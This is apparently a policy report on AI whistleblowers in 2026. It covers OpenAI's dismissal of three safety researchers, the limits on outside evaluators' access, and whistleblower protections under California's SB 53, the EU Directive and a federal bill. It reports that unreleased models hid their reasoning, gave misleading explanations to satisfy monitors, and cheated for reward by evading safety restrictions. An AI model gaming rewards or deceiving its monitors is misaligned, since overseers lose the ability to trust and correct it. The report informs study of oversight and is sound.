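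On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safety bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, so he had evidently not lost all of it by speaking out. Under OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, former employees who criticized the company risked losing their equity.

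### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was on the company's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment (making models act as people intend), according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

All three cared about being able to monitor how models reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should keep this monitoring possible. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three of its competitors.

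*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

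Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak told colleagues he was worried that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

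On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, by Balesni's account, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

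| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one email by mistake and reported it |

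OpenAI gave a more general explanation in public, saying that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

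OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, Huo reports. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of them mishandled.

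The researchers addressed their letter, dated 8 October, to OpenAI's board members and several safety bodies, including the committee that can halt a model's release under the California agreement. They denied being The Information's source. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

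### What remains unproven about the dismissals

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three researchers leaked the design of Astra, and Greenblatt denies being the source of a leak. The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. Korbak believes it did, but he is inferring the motive from the fact that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

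OpenAI has two points in its favour. The investigation followed a news report about a valuable commercial secret, so the company had reason to look for a leak whether or not its employees were critics. It had also tolerated blunt criticism from the same people. Zvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent.

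OpenAI has explained little about the dismissals, and the researchers say they received no written account of what they had mishandled. Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, argues that the different reasons given for three simultaneous dismissals suggest a pretext. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because an investigation that searches several people's phones and records may well find different breaches. Stronger evidence of a pretext is that the stated reasons concern activities OpenAI had apparently assigned or approved. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt.

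A third possibility is that the employees OpenAI punished really had broken its rules, but had not understood them. The company said its policies were clear, but Korbak has since called for companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors. If the rules were unclear, other employees would have good reason to avoid evaluators, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Wang said the lesson for remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why".

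As of late November, none of the three appears to have filed a legal claim, and no agency appears to have issued a finding. Whistleblower laws may not cover conversations with a private evaluator, which would be a problem for any such claim. OpenAI's evidence will probably stay private unless a court or a legislature demands it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two days before the dismissals, technology executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. When critics pointed out that the accord had no legal force, Trump said he trusted the executives' pledge because it was "morally binding".

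The accord is therefore weaker than any of the settlements that regulators and prosecutors use. Even under a non-prosecution agreement, a company that breaks its promises may face charges, whereas an AI company that ignores the accord risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure. The signatories were not settling an accusation, so the government had no charge to bring if they broke their promises, and it gave up very little in return for those promises.

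Insiders had at most an indirect part in the accord. Their warnings helped make AI safety a national issue that month, but so did the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised more than the accord called for. On 12 September, responding to the concern that followed Coxon's resignation, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. A company can keep a promise to use an external evaluator while giving that evaluator much less access.

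### Outside evaluators and the employees they may talk to

Employees can usefully report a hazard to an evaluator who has access to the company's staff. The evaluator understands the technology, which a regulator or reporter may not, and can often check a claim against the company's records. METR's first investigation at OpenAI was an early test of this arrangement. OpenAI gave a small team six days in its offices, and METR later said that the company had redacted some of METR's findings.

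On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would do.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
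| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models during training |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The assessors can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, unreleased models and records from the company's monitoring systems. OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord as one reason for the programme.

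Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms under which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules on conversations with employees are much tighter. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns in them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

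An OpenAI employee who wants to report a hazard to the assessors may not be able to. OpenAI keeps a list of staff approved to speak to them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would then probably learn who wanted to talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

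OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an assessor who published every complaint could spread mistakes. But the company could have protected its secrets by restricting what assessors publish, without controlling whom they hear from. The overseer at Millstone, by contrast, had free access to the site.

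Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its own employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Making sharing the default gives a worried employee a better starting point, but the exception still matters because the designs that alarmed the OpenAI researchers were architectures. METR might see the effects of such a design in a model's behaviour, but an employee could not easily warn METR beforehand.

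Zvi welcomes OpenAI's programme and considers the four organisations good choices, but argues, correctly, that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. The gap also shows how hard it is to hold a company to a promise made in a social media post, where nobody has defined the terms or can enforce them.

### What officials did

Most official responses followed the incidents, although insiders influenced several of them.

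| Response | Insider's part | Known result by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley call for investigations, September | Followed Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack | No penalty or duty |
| White House accord, 29 September | Indirect at most | Voluntary promises |
| New York City Council hearing, 5 October | Coxon testified | Bills under consideration |
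| Representative Greg Casar promises to demand answers from OpenAI, October | Followed the three dismissals | No public finding |
| California sues OpenAI, November | None known | Case pending |

California's suit is the only one that could force OpenAI to pay or change its practices without a new law. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He had subpoena power, so he did not have to depend on an employee coming forward.

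Members of Congress have had less success in getting information. According to Koch, OpenAI refused to answer when some of them asked about other incidents. A company does not have to answer a letter from an individual member, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Casar therefore could not compel an answer to his "demand for transparency" about the dismissals unless he persuaded a committee to support it.

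Some legislators proposed binding rules instead. In September Casar and Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. Representative Ro Khanna wanted at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself without meaningful human input, and Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring every AI company operating in the United States to obtain a public charter. Employees' warnings probably drew more attention to these proposals, which would bind companies only if enacted.

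A leak had a more direct effect on a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Wiblin reports that the company had been privately circulating a federal proposal under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a model's training. The Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. After the text leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the states.

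The leaker may not have been an Anthropic employee, since the company had shown the draft to outsiders. Wiblin also thinks the promised changes are too small, because states still could not halt dangerous training. Even so, critics won a concession while the text could still be changed, which is much easier than undoing a law Congress has passed.

### Researchers and managers disagree in November

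On 24 November the news site Axios reported that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether people could control the companies' unreleased models. Axios had interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

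The sources described two main problems. The first was that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward by cheating, including by evading safety restrictions. The second, close to what Balesni and Korbak had warned about, was that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that seemed intended to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that in some tests, the models had been difficult or at times impossible to control.

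The disclosure concerned hazards that outsiders had almost no way to observe, but the public cannot check it because the sources were anonymous. The people who chose to talk to a reporter may also have been more worried than their colleagues, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at the two companies. OpenAI's dismissals had clearly not silenced everyone, though the sources may have withheld their names partly because they feared losing their jobs.

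The companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security.

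The two companies' actions were mixed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused some internal training and postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain time to meet its safety criteria. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and another new model on 17 November, a week before the Axios report. Neither company announced a general halt to releases or training.

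Concern about the most powerful systems extended beyond junior researchers to senior leadership. Two days before the report, Pachocki, one of OpenAI's most senior leaders, had argued for a limit on these systems until reliable ways to control them exist, but he did not commit the company to stopping. Some employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits first, and Anthropic now had public shareholders to satisfy as well.

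Senator Brian Schatz said it would be "absolutely indefensible" for Congress to wait until the following year to act. Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm. To testify publicly, those employees would have to give up the anonymity that had protected them when they spoke to Axios.

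## Laws that protect AI employees who report risks

If an OpenAI or Anthropic employee in California thinks an unreleased model is dangerous, state law protects them, under certain conditions, when they report it to a manager or the attorney general. It does not protect an anonymous conversation with a reporter, which is how employees raised such concerns in November 2026.

Until recently, the main condition for legal protection was that the employee report something illegal, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers broke no law. California and the European Union have narrowed this gap, largely by giving AI developers new legal duties. A federal bill written for AI whistleblowers would go further, but Congress has not passed it.

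### The gap in older laws

Bullock and Arnold, two supporters of the federal bill, call California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. Under that statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of a statute or regulation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

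The statute does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. It also has an exception that lets an employer act against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. Much of what a researcher knows about a model's design could be a trade secret, so a company might use this exception even against an employee who reported a real violation.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes an imaginary company whose staff find that users could trick a new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model anyway. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal. An employee who reported it to a government agency might therefore have had no legal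 remedy if the company fired them.

Federal securities law gives AI employees who report risks only limited protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report fraud against shareholders or another breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

### What SB 53 covers

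California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

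The law's special whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did before he resigned from Anthropic, might not.

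Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53's safety rules. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high, because a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do at least one of the following:

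- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example might not qualify, because tens of millions of dollars is far below the threshold and a person directing the attacks might count as human oversight. The employee would do better to report any false statement the company had made about following its own safety framework. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements of that kind, however small the danger.

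A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but only if the employee suspects a violation of the law.

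Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These requirements provide much of the anonymous route to the board requested in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

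SB 53's quarterly reporting to directors may be too slow for AI incidents. If an employee had reported the suspicious activity that OpenAI's responders noticed in late June 2026, the company could lawfully have waited until after the July attack on Hugging Face to show its directors the report. SB 53 also lets the company run the reporting channel itself, without outside oversight.

In a retaliation suit under SB 53, the burden of proof is nearly the same as under the Energy Department's rule for contractors. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. SB 53 adds a faster remedy, a temporary order that a judge can issue against the company after finding reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other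 employees when deciding. Such an order could keep someone in their job during a case that might take years, as Walter Tamosaitis's did at Hanford.

SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The ban would not cover everything in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements. A company could still ask a departing researcher not to criticise it in public, as long as the researcher could still report to the attorney general and the other permitted recipients.

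### How a safety framework becomes enforceable

SB 53 may help employees most by making companies' previously voluntary safety policies legally binding. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Section 1102.5 now protects any employee, whatever their job, who reports a violation of a company's published safety policy, because such a violation is illegal. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), gives these violations as an example of what any California-based employee can report.

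The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. An employee who knows that managers are skipping promised internal checks can therefore report a violation even if the model is never released.

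Companies could use their frameworks to make other voluntary promises binding. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework included the access it has promised to outside evaluators, denying that access could be a violation. A promise made only in a social media post or the White House accord creates no such duty under SB 53.

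But each company still decides most of what it promises in its framework, and vague promises are hard to break. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. An employee might report a release that appears to break the public framework and then learn that managers had already changed it. The employee should still be protected, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the release broke the framework.

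The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, since one with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so an insider cannot bring the equivalent of a qui tam suit.

The public has little way of knowing how many employees have used SB 53 to report risks. Their reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, so employees may have come forward even though no cases have been published. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual anonymized summary of the reports.

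New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. According to Kodama and Chen, it is quite similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The added detail should help whistleblowers, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. California's protections are for staff based in California, so employees in New York and Illinois cannot assume they are covered by them.

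### The European Union's rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive to breaches of that Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). A guide by Koivula and Koch gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extension takes effect. The Directive already covered some AI hazards before then because it also applies to product safety, consumer protection and data protection.

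The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects anyone who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. It also protects people who help them, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation. The working relationship must come under EU law, so a researcher with a French contract would qualify, but one in San Francisco with a Californian contract would not.

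People can report to their organisation, a public authority or both at once. Organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employer that then punishes the person has to prove that it had another reason. Nobody can sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

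Unlike SB 53, the Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. Usually the person must first report internally or to an authority and wait up to three months, or six in complex cases, for adequate action. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have applied these rules differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

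A company's own framework is less directly enforceable in the EU than in California. A researcher would probably have to connect a release to a duty in the AI Act, such as Article 55's requirement that the riskiest general-purpose models have adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, so California law may better protect employees worried about unreleased systems.

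Some companies have made a broader promise by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Kodama and Chen report that signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, if those people have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The promise applies even if the information does not concern a breach of the law.

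At the end of November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to certain AI providers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents anonymously. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions without giving a name. A separate channel for complaints, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires people to identify themselves.

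The inbox reduces the risk of exposure to an employer, which George Galatis faced at Millstone when an NRC investigator discussed his charges with the company. Officials cannot name an employee who reports anonymously, although a detailed report about a small project could still identify its author. Koivula and Koch expect reports to national authorities to carry the strongest legal protection, since those authorities can refer a case to the EU.

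### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job or the size of the company, if they report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. It would probably have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about weak security at OpenAI.

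The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay with interest. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the person into arbitration first.

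Some of the bill's supporters want Congress to strengthen it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly. A company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence.

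This objection is partly right. The bill protects people who *reasonably believe* that the company failed to respond, so they would not have to prove that it did. But someone who reported a danger as soon as they found it might have no protection, because the company would not yet have had time to respond. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would fix this.

Gitau and colleagues are also right to be concerned about equity. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. Double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only the cash, and about $1.1 million if it included equity. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested equity, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly.

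Their other proposals include the following:

- Protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law.
- Protect outside evaluators who have access to a company's non-public systems under a written agreement.
- Presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise.
- Fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.
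- Forbid retaliation that affects an employee's immigration status.
- Ban contracts that discourage protected reports, even if the employer never enforces them.

The proposal on state law may be the most important for frontier developers. Without it, an employee who reported a breach of a safety framework might have no federal protection, because SB 53 is a state law. The 90-day presumption carries more risk of abuse, since an employee who expected to be dismissed could file a report to delay the dismissal. But an employer with records of earlier performance problems could rebut the presumption.

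The proposed fine for retaliation would be out of proportion to California's penalty for breaching a safety framework. A company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million for retaliating against an employee who reported a breach, but only $1 million for the breach itself. Raising the penalty for the breach would make more sense than lowering the fine for retaliation.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

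### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could also weaken California's protections by removing the safety duties they partly depend on. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the draft also included protections for whistleblowers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft was stricter than SB 53 in some respects, with two outside audits a year for the largest developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

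Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The effect on employees would depend on what, if anything, replaced the state rules. Section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations as well as state ones. If Congress required companies to follow their safety frameworks, an employee who reported a breach would still be reporting a violation of law. If Congress removed the state duty without replacing it, breaking a framework would be legal again, and section 1102.5 would no longer protect an employee who reported only that.

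Other federal proposals pose different risks to state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state rules only where they conflict with it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors and members of Congress from both parties objected, and Florida's governor argued that an executive order cannot block state legislation.

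The prospects changed again when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models and workers' welfare. But Trump can veto their bills, and any current bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

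### One researcher and four possible recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer learns that the company released a model without running a test that its published framework required. The table shows, for each of four people the researcher might tell, whether the law would protect the researcher from retaliation. The California column applies to a job in California, and the EU column applies to a contract under EU law.

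| Recipient | California law | EU law | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes the release broke the AI Act | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes the company broke federal law or responded inadequately to a serious danger |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluator | No | Probably not | No |
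| Journalist | No | Only after other channels fail, or in an emergency | No |

If the manager approved the release, a researcher in California can go straight to the attorney general, who can sue over the breach. The Directive also does not require people to report internally first.

All three systems give the weakest protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. An organisation such as METR is neither a government agency nor part of the company, so a company could dismiss a researcher for talking to it and argue that none of these laws applied. OpenAI, for example, dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and two of them said the company had objected to their dealings with outside organisations. A researcher who reported to the attorney general first would be protected for that report, but not for a later conversation with an evaluator.

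A journalist could bring public pressure quickly, as OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements showed. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public if other channels have failed, or if they reasonably believe that those channels are futile or that the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal resembles the EU's rule. The researcher would still take a risk, because a court might later decide that the danger was not imminent or that the regulator had done enough.

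### The same report from a contractor

Now suppose the person who discovers the missing test is a freelance tester whom the company pays directly. Under California's two statutes, the tester would probably have no protection for telling any of the four recipients, because both laws protect employees. Under the EU Directive, the tester would have the same protection as the researcher. The proposed federal Act would also treat the tester like an employee, protecting disclosures to a manager or regulator but not to an evaluator or journalist.

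Legal protection for other outside workers depends on who employs them. Section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that use workers supplied by another firm, so an agency worker at an AI company may have protection that a freelancer lacks. Because the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, it would cover retaliation by the staffing agency more clearly than retaliation by the AI company.

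Employees of independent evaluators have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues explain that these employees often test a model through an unpaid partnership between their organisation and the developer. The federal bill would stop the organisation from punishing them, but might not stop the developer from cutting off access to the model. An evaluator that depends on this access may be reluctant to let its staff report the developer.

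### Rewards, trade secrets and mistaken reports

Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal Act offers whistleblowers a share of the penalties they help recover. Supporters of rewards can point to the SEC, which by mid-2025 had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average award was about $5 million, enough to compensate most people for losing a job. Protection from retaliation can at best restore what the employer took, and only after the whistleblower wins the case.

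If California paid whistleblowers a share of its current penalty, at the 15 to 25 per cent usual in False Claims Act cases, somebody who reported one breach of a safety framework would receive at most $150,000 to $250,000. Anthropic engineers earn an estimated $245,000 to $317,000 or so a year in equity alone. California would have to raise the penalty substantially before a percentage reward could offset the risk of dismissal.

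Extending SB 53's protections to contractors and to employees outside the safety team would be less burdensome and seems easier to justify. More people could report to the same officials, with little added risk that competitors would obtain a company's secrets. Bullock and Arnold argue that a law which only forbids retaliation places almost no burden on companies. They understate the burden somewhat, because the high standard of proof employers must meet can make it harder to dismiss an underperforming employee who has filed a report.

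Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit who can receive a report. Bullock and Arnold warn that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without punishment. California deals with this partly by exempting employees' reports from public records requests. Officials who pass the reports to other agencies must also consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The EU Directive allows people to disclose a trade secret only if the disclosure is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. This test is more precise than the broad exception in section 1102.5.

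Security is another reason to tell a regulator before the public. If an employee finds an easy way to make a model help with an attack, publishing the details could help attackers before the company can fix the flaw. A regulator can order or negotiate a repair without revealing the method. But this works only if the agency has staff who understand the report and act on it quickly, which the NRC failed to do for Galatis.

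Some reports will be mistaken, especially since an employee may see only part of a decision. All of these laws protect people who make an honest mistake if they had reasonable grounds. They need to, because few people would report a danger if they could lose their job for being wrong. A mistaken report to a regulator usually takes up some staff time, but making the same accusation publicly can do lasting damage to a company or an individual.

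These concerns support limits on publicity, but they are much weaker reasons to deny protection to an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. Legislators could protect reports to approved evaluators and require the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then consult someone able to judge the hazard, and competitors would not learn the company's secrets.

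## Secrecy at defence sites and confidentiality at AI companies

In 1994 former workers and a worker's widow sued the government over the burning of toxic waste in open trenches at Area 51, a secret Air Force base in Nevada. The suits led the EPA to inspect the base, but the workers never learned what they had breathed in.

The Seattle Times' *Widows' Demand* (1997) reported that the workers risked ten years in prison for disclosing anything about their jobs. An AI company employee who reveals a secret more often risks dismissal or a lawsuit. The two kinds of secrecy also differ in who may hear a safety complaint and whether a court can rule on it.

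### What the workers alleged

The workers said that guards with rifles stood by while trucks unloaded resins, paints and solvents used to make stealth aircraft. Crews then doused the waste with jet fuel and set it on fire. After the ashes had cooled, some men had to climb into the pits to make sure everything had burned.

Robert Frost, the foreman of the sheet-metal workers, became so ill that he missed a week of work, and he filed a claim for his lost wages. He died of liver disease before the hearing in 1990. The claim failed after a company superintendent testified that no burning took place at the base. Walter Kasza, another sheet-metal worker, died of cancer in April 1995.

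A former security guard, Fred Dunham, later contradicted the superintendent. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Area 51 burning revealed*, he describes meeting trucks at the pit on Wednesday mornings, supervising the unloading and signing for 100 gallons of diesel fuel. Dunham was seeking compensation for lung disease, so he had a reason to emphasize the smoke. But he was also admitting that he took part in a practice he believed was forbidden, which makes his account more credible.

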